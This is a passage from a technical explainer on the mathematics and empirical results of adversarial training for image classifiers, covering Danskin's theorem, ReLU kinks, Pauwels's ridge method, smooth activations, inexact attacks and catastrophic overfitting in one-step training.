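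Even so, the restart experiment doesn't show how often an update raises the robust loss. That depends on the angles between the weight gradients at the different perturbations, but the experiment measured only the perturbations and their losses. Two very different perturbations may produce similar weight gradients, in which case a tie between them is harmless. Training also averages the loss over many inputs, so falls on some inputs may outweigh a rise on another.

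### Convergence without descent

An update that raises the robust loss is not necessarily wasted. Suppose the two-weight example starts at the tie again, with a step size of 0.1, and the attack returns the first perturbation. The update moves the weights to (−0.2, −0.1) and raises φ from 0 to 0.1. The second perturbation is now the worst, so a fresh attack finds it, and the next update moves the weights to (−0.1, −0.2), where φ is −0.1. The second perturbation is still the worst, so the third update uses it again and moves the weights to (0, −0.3), where the two losses tie at −0.3.

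Three steps along the descent direction (0, −1) would have led to the same point. Ordinary adversarial training used the first gradient once and the second twice, the same proportions as in DDi's average. But it used only one perturbation per update, so it averaged the gradients over successive updates, which temporarily raised the loss.

This works only because the attack runs again after each update. Three updates against the first perturbation alone would have raised the robust loss to 0.3.

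When the loss is convex in the weights, a general proof is available. The gradient v at any maximiser is then a subgradient of φ. If θ° denotes the best weights, an update of size η changes the squared distance to them as follows:

‖θ − ηv − θ°‖² = ‖θ − θ°‖² − 2η v · (θ − θ°) + η²‖v‖²
≤ ‖θ − θ°‖² − 2η[φ(θ) − φ(θ°)] + η²‖v‖².

The inequality uses only the fact that v is a subgradient. Let R be the initial distance from θ°, and let G be a bound on the length of the gradients. Adding up the inequality over T updates and rearranging shows that the average excess loss, φ(θ) − φ(θ°), is at most

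R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

More updates shrink the first term, and a smaller step size shrinks the second. With η = R/(G√T), the bound becomes RG/√T, so a hundred times as many updates make it ten times smaller. The proof does not require φ to fall with each update. The bound applies to the average over the updates, and therefore to the best of them, but the last one may be worse.

This bound holds whichever maximiser the attack returns. DDi uses the shortest subgradient of φ, while ordinary adversarial training uses whichever one the attack supplies. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) uses the convex version of Danskin's theorem to reduce the min-max problem to one to which standard stochastic subgradient methods apply.

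Ordinary stochastic gradient descent also takes steps that don't lower the overall loss, because it computes each update from a small batch, and a step that lowers the loss on that batch often raises it on the rest of the data. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on PGD examples declined steadily over training despite the flaw in the corollary. Cevher, after marking the corollary as "proven wrong" in a lecture, remarks that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

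The convergence proof does not apply to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that a single exact maximiser can still give a generalised gradient of φ for these networks, but without convexity, a step in the opposite direction may not bring the weights closer to the best ones.

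## What the kinks of ReLU change

The kinks of a ReLU network break the continuity condition in Danskin's theorem. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which also affects their max-pooling units (which output the largest of several values). They set it aside because the kinks have measure zero, and conclude that "we will never encounter the problematic points".

### The measure-zero argument

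A set of measure zero has no volume, so a point drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing in it. For a fixed input x, a unit that computes ReLU(wx + b) has its kink where wx + b = 0, which is a line in the plane of possible values of w and b and so has no area. The argument is therefore correct if the weights are drawn at random from such a distribution.

Computers round numbers, though, so a ReLU's input is sometimes exactly zero, and the training code then needs a value for the slope there. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) reports that this choice matters in practice, mainly because deep-learning software uses 32-bit precision by default.

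Training also steps over kinks without landing on them. Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, considers one unit with the squared loss ½(ReLU(wx + b) − y)². While the unit is off, the gradient in (w, b) is zero. Just after the unit switches on, the gradient is about −y(x, 1), however small the step that switched it on. As with the gradient in the input, no constant limits how fast this gradient can change, so convergence proofs that assume such a constant do not apply. But the gradient the code computes on either side of a kink is correct at that point, so stepping over kinks does not refute the step claim.

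The measure-zero argument fails when an optimiser chooses the point. The function |θ| has a single kink, at θ = 0, and any method that minimises |θ| moves towards it. In *GD doesn't make the cut*, Kumar (2024) quotes Thomas Laurent and James von Brecht's result that "local minima of ReLU networks are generically nondifferentiable".

An adversary's choice of perturbation can lead to kinks in the same way. With the weights fixed, the network is linear in any region of inputs where no unit switches on or off, so the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, is convex in the input there. A convex function on a bounded region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner. The sides here are kinks and pixel limits, and with n pixels, at least n sides meet at each corner. So some worst perturbation is always at such a corner, and if it leaves k pixels short of their limits, at least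 k units are exactly at their kinks.

A perturbation that pushes every pixel to its limit, as FGSM usually does, need not lie on a kink. If the only maximiser is away from any kink, Danskin's theorem still applies despite kinks elsewhere, because its proof uses the gradient only near maximisers.

### A maximiser that stays on a kink

Let θ and δ both lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss be

g(θ, δ) = −|θ − δ| = −ReLU(θ − δ) − ReLU(δ − θ).

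This network has two ReLU units, with δ as the input and θ acting as a bias. For every θ in the range, the worst perturbation is δ = θ, where the loss is 0, so the robust loss φ and its slope are 0 throughout. The kink is the diagonal line θ = δ. The worst perturbation always puts the pair (θ, δ) on this line, even though the line has measure zero in the square of possible pairs and a random pair would land on it with probability zero.

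Suppose the attack misses slightly and returns δ = θ + 0.001. The loss there is −0.001, almost the maximum, but the gradient in θ with δ held fixed is +1. If the attack returns δ = θ − 0.001 instead, the gradient is −1. A more accurate attack does not help, because the gradient stays at +1 or −1 however small the miss is. In the smooth example θδ − δ²/2 from earlier, the gradient in θ at a fixed δ is δ, so a miss of 0.001 changes the gradient by only 0.001.

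The fact that training never lands on the kink is therefore not reassuring. At the kink, the software would give both units the same slope s, and their contributions of −s and +s would cancel to give 0, the correct answer. But getting the correct answer there also depends on how the code writes the function. For example, ReLU(−t) − ReLU(t) + t is zero for every t, but software that sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0 computes a slope of 1 at t = 0.

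A wrong gradient does no damage in this example because φ is flat, but it can if we add θ/2 to the loss. The robust loss is then φ(θ) = θ/2, with a slope of 0.5 everywhere, but the gradient is 1.5 if the attack lands just above θ and −0.5 if it lands just below. In the second case, the update increases θ and the robust loss rises. If the attack lands equally often on each side, the gradients average 0.5, which is correct. If it always lands below, training pushes θ to 1, where the robust loss is highest. Each θ has only one maximiser, so ties do not cause this failure.

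### Clarke's version of the theorem

Frank Clarke extended Danskin's theorem to functions with kinks. The Clarke subdifferential of a function at a point, written ∂, contains every limit of gradients at nearby points where the gradient exists, and all weighted averages of those limits. For the ReLU at zero, the limits are 0 and 1, so the subdifferential is the interval from 0 to 1. For −|t| at zero, it is the interval from −1 to 1. Where the gradient exists and is continuous, the subdifferential contains only the gradient.

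In place of Danskin's joint continuity, Clarke's theorem needs a weaker condition. When weights and perturbations converge to a point, the limits of their generalised gradients in θ must be generalised gradients at that point. Then

∂φ(θ) is contained in the set of weighted averages of ∂_θ g(θ, δ), over all maximisers δ.

Pauwels (2023), in *Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems*, calls this the envelope formula. It differentiates g in θ with δ held fixed. The set on the right always contains the generalised gradients of φ, but it may contain much else. The two sets are equal if g is convex in θ or, more generally, regular in θ. A function is regular at a point if its slope in each direction h equals the largest value of h · v over its generalised gradients v.

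The function |t| is regular at zero because it rises with slope 1 in both directions, and 1 is the largest value in the interval from −1 to 1. The function −|t| is not regular at zero, because its slope is −1 in both directions while the largest value in the interval is still 1.

Pauwels uses −|θ − δ| to show how many extra values the envelope formula can give. At every θ, the formula gives the whole interval from −1 to 1, although the only generalised gradient of φ is 0. Without regularity, a subgradient of the loss at a single maximiser can therefore point in a wrong direction, even if the maximiser is exact. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* describes an update that uses such a subgradient.

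For ReLU networks, regularity is likely to fail where a maximiser sits on a kink. A unit bends the loss upward if it adds to the loss when it switches on, and downward if it subtracts from it. Only upward bends are regular, but the loss cannot peak at one unless it is flat on both sides. Only a downward bend can keep a maximiser on the kink as the weights θ change, and the unit that produces it usually bends the loss downward in θ as well.

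### Requiring a zero component in the perturbation

The alternative that Pauwels studies, the parametric optimality formula, differentiates g in θ and δ together. A joint generalised gradient is a pair (u, v), where u is the part for the weights and v the part for the perturbation. The formula keeps only the pairs with v = 0:

∂φ(θ) is contained in the set of weighted averages of all u for which (u, 0) is in ∂g(θ, δ), over all maximisers δ.

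In the example, the joint gradient is (1, −1) when δ is above θ and (−1, 1) when δ is below it. On the kink, the joint subdifferential is the segment between these two gradients, which contains every pair (s, −s) with s from −1 to 1. The second component is zero only if s = 0, so the formula gives u = 0, the correct slope. If we add θ/2 to the loss, the pairs become (0.5 + s, −s) and the formula gives 0.5, which is also correct.

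The chain rule explains why the zero matters. Let the weights follow a path θ(t), and let δ(t) be a maximiser at each time t. The robust loss along the path is g(θ(t), δ(t)). For well-behaved losses and paths, one can choose δ(t) so that it moves smoothly except at finitely many times. At almost every time, φ then changes at the rate

u · θ′(t) + v · δ′(t)

for every generalised gradient (u, v) of g at that point. If v = 0, the second term vanishes and u alone gives the change in φ.

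In the example, δ moves at the same speed as θ, so the pair (1, −1) contributes 1 from the first term and −1 from the second, which cancel, as they should when φ is constant. The envelope formula allows u = 1 but omits the second term. That term is zero at a smooth maximiser inside the allowed region, as in the earlier chain-rule argument, but it may be nonzero at a kink.

The parametric optimality formula can also include slopes that φ does not have. Pauwels gives the loss −δ·min(|θ|, 1) + min(0, δ), for which φ is 0 everywhere. At θ = 0, every nonnegative δ is a maximiser and the formula includes nonzero slopes, although it gives only 0 at nearby values of θ.

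### Pauwels's convergence result

Pauwels, in work that first appeared in 2021, analyses a procedure called the ridge method. At each step it finds an exact global maximiser δₖ for the current weights θₖ, picks a uₖ for which (uₖ, 0) is in ∂g(θₖ, δₖ), and sets

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − αₖuₖ.

The step sizes αₖ must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.

The convergence theorem assumes that the loss is definable and locally Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded on any bounded region. Definability rules out functions that oscillate or branch at ever smaller scales. The simplest definable functions, such as |t| and the ReLU, have graphs that can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. Larger definable classes also include exponentials and logarithms, so they cover cross-entropy loss. A standard ReLU network is definable because it combines finitely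 many definable functions.

For a definable loss, the parametric optimality formula has a property that Pauwels calls conservativity. Integrating the slopes it gives along any path through weight space always yields the change in φ, whichever allowed value is used at each point. The envelope formula lacks this property. For −|θ − δ|, it allows a slope of 1 at every θ, which would imply that φ rises by 1 between −0.5 and 0.5, although φ stays at 0.

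Conservativity makes the method reduce φ in the long run, though individual steps may still raise it. As the steps shrink, the weights approximately follow a curve with θ′(t) = −u. Along this curve, φ changes at the rate u · θ′(t) = −‖u‖², so it keeps falling until the formula allows u = 0.

The theorem says that if the weights stay bounded, the robust loss converges, and every limit point θ̄ of the weights satisfies the condition

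λ₁u₁ + … + λₘuₘ = 0.

Each uᵢ comes from a pair (uᵢ, 0) in ∂g(θ̄, δᵢ), each δᵢ is a global maximiser at θ̄, and the coefficients λᵢ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The sum needs at most one more maximiser than there are weights. If there is only one maximiser and the loss is smooth around it, the condition reduces to a zero gradient in θ with the maximiser held fixed.

Every local minimum of φ satisfies this condition, but so do other points, including local maxima. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a robust model, and it gives no rate of convergence.

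Pauwels shows that definability matters by constructing a loss for which the method fails. The construction starts from a square of side 1, replaces it with four squares of side ¼, and repeats this inside each smaller square forever. The four squares sit so that their shadows on each axis cover it completely. The points that remain form a fractal set C, and every vertical line through the original square meets C. The loss is

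g(θ, δ) = θ − 2 · (the distance from (θ, δ) to C).

For each θ between 0 and 1, the adversary can reach C, so φ(θ) = θ and the slope is 1. But the distance to C is so rough near C that the formula allows every slope from −1 to 3. These include 0, so the method may stop at any starting point, even though φ could still fall. The chain-rule argument fails because the maximiser moves so erratically with θ that the total distance it travels is infinite. Ties are not the cause, since all but countably many values of θ have a single maximiser. No finite ReLU network can produce this loss.

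### How far the theorem covers adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training computes the gradient with the perturbation held fixed, as in the envelope formula, instead of using the ridge method. The two methods agree when the loss is smooth around the maximiser, but they can differ when the maximiser is at a kink.

For definable losses, Pauwels shows that the parametric optimality formula gives only the gradient of φ at almost every θ. This is close to what Mądry and colleagues wanted to establish, but for a different formula. In the example −|θ − δ|, the envelope formula gives an interval of slopes at every θ, so it fails on more than a set of measure zero.

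The theorem also requires exact global maximisation, which PGD cannot guarantee for a neural network. A point close to the maximiser isn't enough, because just off the kink in the example, the joint gradient is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No pair with a zero second component exists there, so the ridge method gives no update.

Constraints need extra care too, since Pauwels states the problem without limits on δ. At the edge of the allowed region the loss may still be rising in δ, as it does at the worst perturbation in logistic regression, and then no pair (u, 0) exists. One can remove the limits by clipping δ before it enters the network and charging the adversary for any distance outside the region:

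F(θ, δ) = g(θ, Π(δ)) − ‖δ − Π(δ)‖,

where Π moves δ to the nearest allowed perturbation. The maximisers and the robust loss stay the same, and F is still definable for the usual limit on each pixel. If the original loss is smooth around a maximiser on the edge, the parametric optimality formula applied to F gives the ordinary gradient at the fixed maximiser.

Common training schedules also violate the step-size condition. Kumar points out that they often multiply the learning rate by a constant below 1 at regular intervals, which makes the sum of the step sizes finite. Pauwels's result therefore shows that a sound method exists for ReLU networks, but not that the usual method is sound.

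### Replacing ReLU with a smooth function

If kinks cause much of the difficulty in adversarial training, removing them should produce more robust networks. Xie, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with a one-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 levels, and tested it with a 200-step PGD attack of the same size.

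Robust accuracy was 33.0% with ReLU and 42.3% with SiLU, the smooth function t · sigmoid(t). Switching to SiLU also raised accuracy on clean images from 68.8% to 69.7%. The other smooth functions tested raised robust accuracy by at least 5.7 percentage points over ReLU.

Besides being smooth, SiLU differs from ReLU by giving nonzero outputs for negative inputs. To rule this out as the cause, Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which has no kink and is exactly zero for negative inputs. It reached 40.3% robust accuracy. They also tested ELU, which has a kink unless its parameter is 1. Raising the parameter from 1 to 2 lowered robust accuracy by 7.9 points with ELU, but by only 0.5 points with CELU, a version that stays smooth across that range.

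The results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. Softplus and GELU, another smooth relative of ReLU, raised robust accuracy by 2.3 and 0.7 points, but SiLU and ELU did worse than ReLU. Their training error was also higher, by 4.1 and 10.6 points, so these networks had trouble fitting even the training data.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, offer an explanation. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. One family of functions they used is

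t / (1 + e^(−αt)),

which is SiLU when α = 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. Its greatest curvature is α/2.

| Function | Greatest curvature | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU (α = 1) | 0.5 | 48.08% |
| Same family, α = 14 | 7 | 54.79% |
| ReLU | infinite | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 51.69% |

SiLU and the version with α = 14 are both smooth, so they meet Danskin's smoothness condition, but their robust accuracies differ by 6.7 points. Meeting the condition therefore cannot explain the gain over ReLU. The best results came with a maximum curvature between 4 and 10, across two network architectures and three training methods.

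Yu and colleagues suggest that too little curvature leaves the network nearly linear, while too much makes the loss change sharply with the weights. They measured this sharpness on networks trained without attacks, so the link to robustness is indirect. They also ran each setting only once, which makes the 0.3-point difference between GELU and ReLU hard to interpret.

*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven activation functions on CIFAR-10 and reached a different conclusion. With a fixed learning rate, ReLU did best, at 67.96% against 49.72% for softplus. With a decreasing rate, softplus reached 58.86% and ReLU only 50.67%. The test was weak because it used the one-step FGSM attack and added random noise to the attacked images, which can disrupt the perturbation. The reversal nevertheless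 suggests that the training schedule can matter as much as the choice of function.

Two other papers found small or uneven benefits from smooth activation functions. *GmNet* (2025) reports 46.7% accuracy under PGD for a ResNet-18 variant with GELU and 45.7% with ReLU. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025), which studies networks that rate image quality, concludes that smooth functions give little protection on their own but can strengthen defences based on training.

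### Better attacks or better weight updates

A smooth activation function could help in two ways. Its gradient in the input may help the attack find more damaging perturbations during training, or its gradient in the weights may produce better updates. Xie and colleagues separated these effects by keeping ReLU in the forward pass and changing only the gradients. They replaced ReLU's slope with that of a softplus, sigmoid(10t), which rises gradually from 0 to 1.

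| Slope used in the attack | Slope used in the weight update | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Softplus | ReLU | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| ReLU | Softplus | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Softplus | Softplus | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Changing the weight updates contributed 2.8 points, and changing the attack contributed 1.5. The softplus slope strengthened the one-step attack, which cut an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to 12.9%, compared with 16.9% using the ReLU slope. Extra computation can partly replace the benefit of this stronger attack, since a two-step attack with ordinary ReLU gradients raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points. Extra computation did not replace the better weight updates, since doubling the length of training lowered the training loss but reduced robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

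The gain from better weight updates would be expected if maximisers often sit near kinks. In the example −|θ − δ|, replacing the ReLU's slope with sigmoid(10t) changes the gradient from ±1 to −tanh(5(θ − δ)). When the attack misses the maximiser by 0.001, the new gradient is about 0.005 in size, close to the correct value of 0.

But the softplus slope changes the gradient near every kink, including kinks unrelated to the adversary. Xie and colleagues found that it also improved training without attacks, raising clean accuracy from 76.8% to 77.0%. Kumar likewise found that GELU networks converged faster than ReLU networks in ordinary training, although the difference disappeared with batch normalisation. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) gives a more general reason why kinks could make adversarial training harder. For ReLU networks, its bound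 on the change in gradient between two points includes a constant that does not shrink as the points get closer.

Better gradients also account for less than half of the improvement from 33.0% to 42.3%. Using the softplus slope throughout raised robust accuracy to 36.9%. Using softplus in the forward pass as well raised it to 38.7%, and replacing softplus with SiLU added the remaining 3.6 points. The later comparisons replaced the whole function, so they cannot separate the effect of better attacks from that of better weight updates.

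## When the attack does not find the maximum

Danskin's formula holds even if the loss has many separate peaks in the perturbation, but it needs the gradient at a global maximiser, the top of the highest peak. An attack such as PGD climbs from its starting point, so it may stop on a lower peak. Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* that maximising a non-concave function is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

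Mądry and colleagues' restarts suggest that for image classifiers the peaks PGD reaches are about equally high, though they concede that isolated higher ones may exist. But a nearly maximal loss does not guarantee a useful gradient. In the earlier example with the losses 2a + b and −a + b − 0.01, the first perturbation has the higher loss at a = b = 0. Suppose the attack returns the second, whose loss is only 0.01 lower. A step of size η against its gradient moves the weights to (η, −η), where the first loss is η. The robust loss φ therefore rises from 0 to η, however small the step.

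### Applying the theorem to a smaller region

Mądry and colleagues reply that the theorem still applies to a smaller region S′ around the local maximum, chosen so that nothing in S′ has a higher loss. The local maximiser is then a global one for

φ_S′(θ) = the maximum of g(θ, δ) over all δ in S′,

and its gradient gives the slope of φ_S′, if no other point in S′ ties with it. They conclude that the update lowers the loss at this particular adversarial example and so makes progress towards a robust model.

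The update does lower the loss at that example, but the progress doesn't follow. Because S′ is only part of S, φ_S′ is a lower bound on φ, and lowering a lower bound may leave φ unchanged or even raise it. Consider the loss

g(θ, δ) = δ² + θδ,

with θ and δ between −1 and 1. It has a peak at each end of the range of δ, with heights 1 + θ on the right and 1 − θ on the left, so φ(θ) = 1 + |θ|. At θ = 0.5 the lowest point between the peaks is δ = −0.25. An attack that starts to the left of it climbs to δ = −1, where the loss is 0.5, and misses the right peak at 1.5. The gradient in θ at δ = −1 is −1, so a step of 0.1 raises θ to 0.6. The loss at δ = −1 falls to 0.4, as promised, while the robust loss rises to 1.6.

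The region also changes during training. At θ = 0.6 the lowest point has moved to δ = −0.3, so an attack that starts at −0.28 now climbs the right peak instead of the left. Each update may therefore lower a different φ_S′, depending on the current weights and where the attack started, so the argument gives no single function that training keeps reducing. Random starts help. At θ = 0.5 a uniformly random start leads to the right peak 62.5% of the time, so the average gradient is 0.25. The true slope of φ is 1, so the average update is too small but goes in the right direction.

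The argument also allows S′ to be a single point. Any perturbation is the worst one in a region that contains nothing else, so the same reasoning would justify training on random noise, which gave Goodfellow and colleagues' networks almost no protection. PGD is better than noise because it finds much higher losses, but this is an experimental finding and does not follow from the theorem.

### An attack stuck in a flat region

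The attack can also return a point with no gradient at all. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives an example with a single ReLU unit and squared loss. The clean input and the target output are both 0, the adversary may choose any input x′ between −1 and 1, and the loss is

max(θx′, 0)².

At θ = 1 the worst input is x′ = 1, where the loss is 1 and the gradient in θ is 2. A gradient descent step with learning rate 0.25 halves θ and cuts the robust loss from 1 to 0.25.

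At x′ = 0, the loss and its gradients in θ and x′ are all zero. An attack that starts from the clean input therefore never moves, and the weight receives no update, although the robust loss is still 1. The same happens from any starting point between −1 and 0, because the ReLU outputs zero there. Squaring the ReLU makes its slope continuous, and this loss meets all of Danskin's conditions, so the ReLU's kink does not cause the failure.

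The smaller-region argument also covers this case. On the interval from −1 to 0, the loss is zero for every positive θ, so a slope of zero is correct for that region but useless for training. With uniformly random starts, half of the attacks reach x′ = 1, so the average gradient is 1, half the true slope.

### The term that exact attacks make vanish

Write A(θ) for the perturbation that the attack returns against the model with weights θ. The loss that training sees is g(θ, A(θ)), and by the chain rule its total derivative is

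∇_θ g(θ, A(θ)) + DA(θ)ᵀ ∇_δ g(θ, A(θ)),

where DA(θ) holds the rates at which the perturbation changes with the weights. Ordinary adversarial training uses the first term and drops the second, which contains what the literature calls the implicit gradient.

If the attack finds a smooth maximum inside the allowed region, ∇_δ g is zero and the second term vanishes. A pixel also contributes nothing if it is at its limit and the loss would keep rising beyond it, because a small change in the weights does not move the pixel. If the attack stops before it reaches a maximum, neither reason justifies dropping the term.

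The earlier loss θδ − δ²/2 shows how large it can be. At θ = 0.5, the maximiser is δ = 0.5 and the slope of φ is 0.5. An attack that starts at δ = 0 and takes gradient steps of size 0.5 halves its distance to the maximiser with each step.

| Attack steps | Perturbation found | Gradient at fixed perturbation | Total derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.469 |
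| 3 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.492 |

Each additional attack step halves the error of the gradient at the fixed perturbation and divides the error of the total derivative by four. The term missing from the fixed-perturbation gradient therefore matters most when the attack has few steps.

The total derivative also has a weakness. It is the gradient of the loss under one particular attack, and that loss can never exceed φ. A model can lower it by becoming robust, but also by making the maximum harder for that attack to find.

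The sign function in FGSM and the usual form of PGD makes DA(θ) zero or undefined everywhere, so the question hardly arises for these attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues noted this for FGSM. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about one-step attacks with random starts.

### Training through the attack

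To keep the implicit term, Zhang and colleagues replaced the sign step with an ordinary gradient step. Their method, Fast-BAT, treats training as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another and may have its own objective. The formula for the implicit term skips pixels at their limits and ignores the second derivative of the loss with respect to the input, on the grounds that ReLU networks are piecewise linear.

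On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, Fast-BAT reached 45.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over ten runs. FGSM with a random start reached 41.9% and two-step PGD training reached 41.7%. With ε = 16/255, Fast-BAT reached 18.8%, FGSM with a random start 12.5%, and two-step PGD training 15.4%. An epoch of Fast-BAT took 61 seconds, compared with 23 for FGSM with a random start.

These comparisons change the attack as well as the weight update, so they don't isolate the effect of the implicit term. Under their stated settings for ε = 8/255, Zhang and colleagues also gave the term only about 0.5% of its weight in the exact total derivative. They do report that a suitable weight helps prevent the sudden collapses that can occur in one-step training.

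Fiez and colleagues train the model against the attack algorithm itself rather than a true maximum, using the total derivative. They prove that this approaches a stationary point of the loss under that attack if both the loss and the attack are smooth. Projecting a perturbation back into the allowed region introduces a kink that violates the smoothness condition, so their experiment on handwritten digits used ten steps of plain gradient ascent, without taking the gradient's sign or projecting.

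Networks trained on the total derivative were more accurate under attack than networks trained on the gradient at the fixed perturbation, including when the test attack took up to 40 steps. But without projection, the perturbations had no fixed limit ε, so the results are weak evidence about the standard setting. The theorem also does not cover the network, which used ReLU and max-pooling units. Goodfellow and colleagues' differentiable attacks had regularised less well than FGSM, so the evidence for the extra term in the total derivative is mixed.

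Results on a toy problem in the same paper, with one parameter on each side, match the table above. When the adversary took 100 steps, training did not reach the optimum with either gradient, but it got much closer with the total derivative. With 1,000 steps, training reached the optimum with both, because the two gradients were nearly equal by then.

### Networks that resist only the one-step attack

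An inexact attack can do worse than slow training down. Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and then tested it with full access to the model:

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, but it misclassified every image perturbed by PGD. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to "label leaking". FGSM produces such a restricted set of perturbations that the network can overfit to them, and because FGSM uses the correct label to compute each perturbation, the perturbation can carry information about that label.

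The FGSM-trained network's accuracy fell to 53.7% on FGSM images made against a separate, ordinarily trained network. An attacker with no access to the model did far more damage than one who ran the same attack with full access, because training had made the network's own gradient unreliable for finding its weaknesses. For smaller perturbations, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD, and Mądry and colleagues consider FGSM a reasonable attack to train on in that case.

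### Catastrophic overfitting

The failure, called catastrophic overfitting, usually comes suddenly after a period in which one-step training works. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) followed a ResNet-18 network trained on FGSM examples of CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% within one epoch, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before then, FGSM had been finding nearly as high a loss as PGD, whose average loss was never more than 5% higher.

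FGSM finds the exact maximum if the input gradient is the same throughout the allowed region. To measure how far this holds, Andriushchenko and Flammarion computed the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Its average dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. Even a network with only one convolutional layer can collapse, and a single filter may be enough to make its loss strongly non-linear around an image.

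Starting FGSM from a random point had seemed to solve the problem, but it only postponed the collapse to larger perturbations. At ε = 10/255, robust accuracy was again 0%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well as the random start, at 45.4% against 45.6%. The usual explanation had been that random starts made the perturbations more varied, so that they no longer always pushed every pixel to its limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing ten-step PGD perturbations to the limits during training. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD, so the variety was unnecessary.

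Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that encourages input gradients to align across the allowed region. This keeps the loss close to linear there, so one attack step is enough. GradAlign prevented the collapse even at ε = 16/255, but it is slow for a one-step method. In Zhang and colleagues' timings, an epoch took 75 seconds, longer than with Fast-BAT.

### Remedies and explanations since 2025

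Newer papers give different explanations for the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before it, a few "abnormal" examples appear for which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular output. On this view, the network overfits to the perturbation as a trigger, which resembles the label leaking described by Mądry and colleagues.

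Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two successive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. A moving average of the weights, which changes more slowly, stayed robust throughout.

Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss, g(θ, A(θ)) in the notation above, changed by at most 7.5%, but after the collapse the model lost 69–77% of its robustness (its accuracy under a stronger attack) along the same path. The training gradient therefore barely pushed the weights back towards the robust region.

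Pan's fix is to reset the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best. A modified one-step method with this safeguard did not collapse in any of four CIFAR-10 runs. Without it, two of the four did. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 for this method and some of the 19 other fast methods in Pan's comparison, with multi-step PGD training for reference:

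| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint from each run that does best against PGD, which may predate the collapse. NuAT and LIET are other one-step methods, and NuAT's success on one dataset carried over poorly to another. A method that suppresses abnormal examples averaged 8.7% on Tiny-ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points between runs.

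As of late 2026, the best one-step methods match multi-step training on these benchmarks, but their stability remains uncertain. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. One failed run kept its validation accuracy under PGD while its robustness on the test set vanished, so the safeguard would not have detected the failure. The reset also cannot save plain FGSM, because its averaged weights eventually drift too. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports similar instability. Its modified step reached 49.6% on CIFAR-10 with 1.42 times as much computation as FGSM training, but the same recipe with the ordinary FGSM step collapsed in one of three runs.

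*SORA* (2026) groups other current remedies by strategy, including random noise and step sizes that adapt during training. Pan's safeguard instead checks the model with a stronger attack than the one used for training. When training uses only one-step examples, the loss on those examples stays low and so does not reveal the problem.

### A high loss is not always an error

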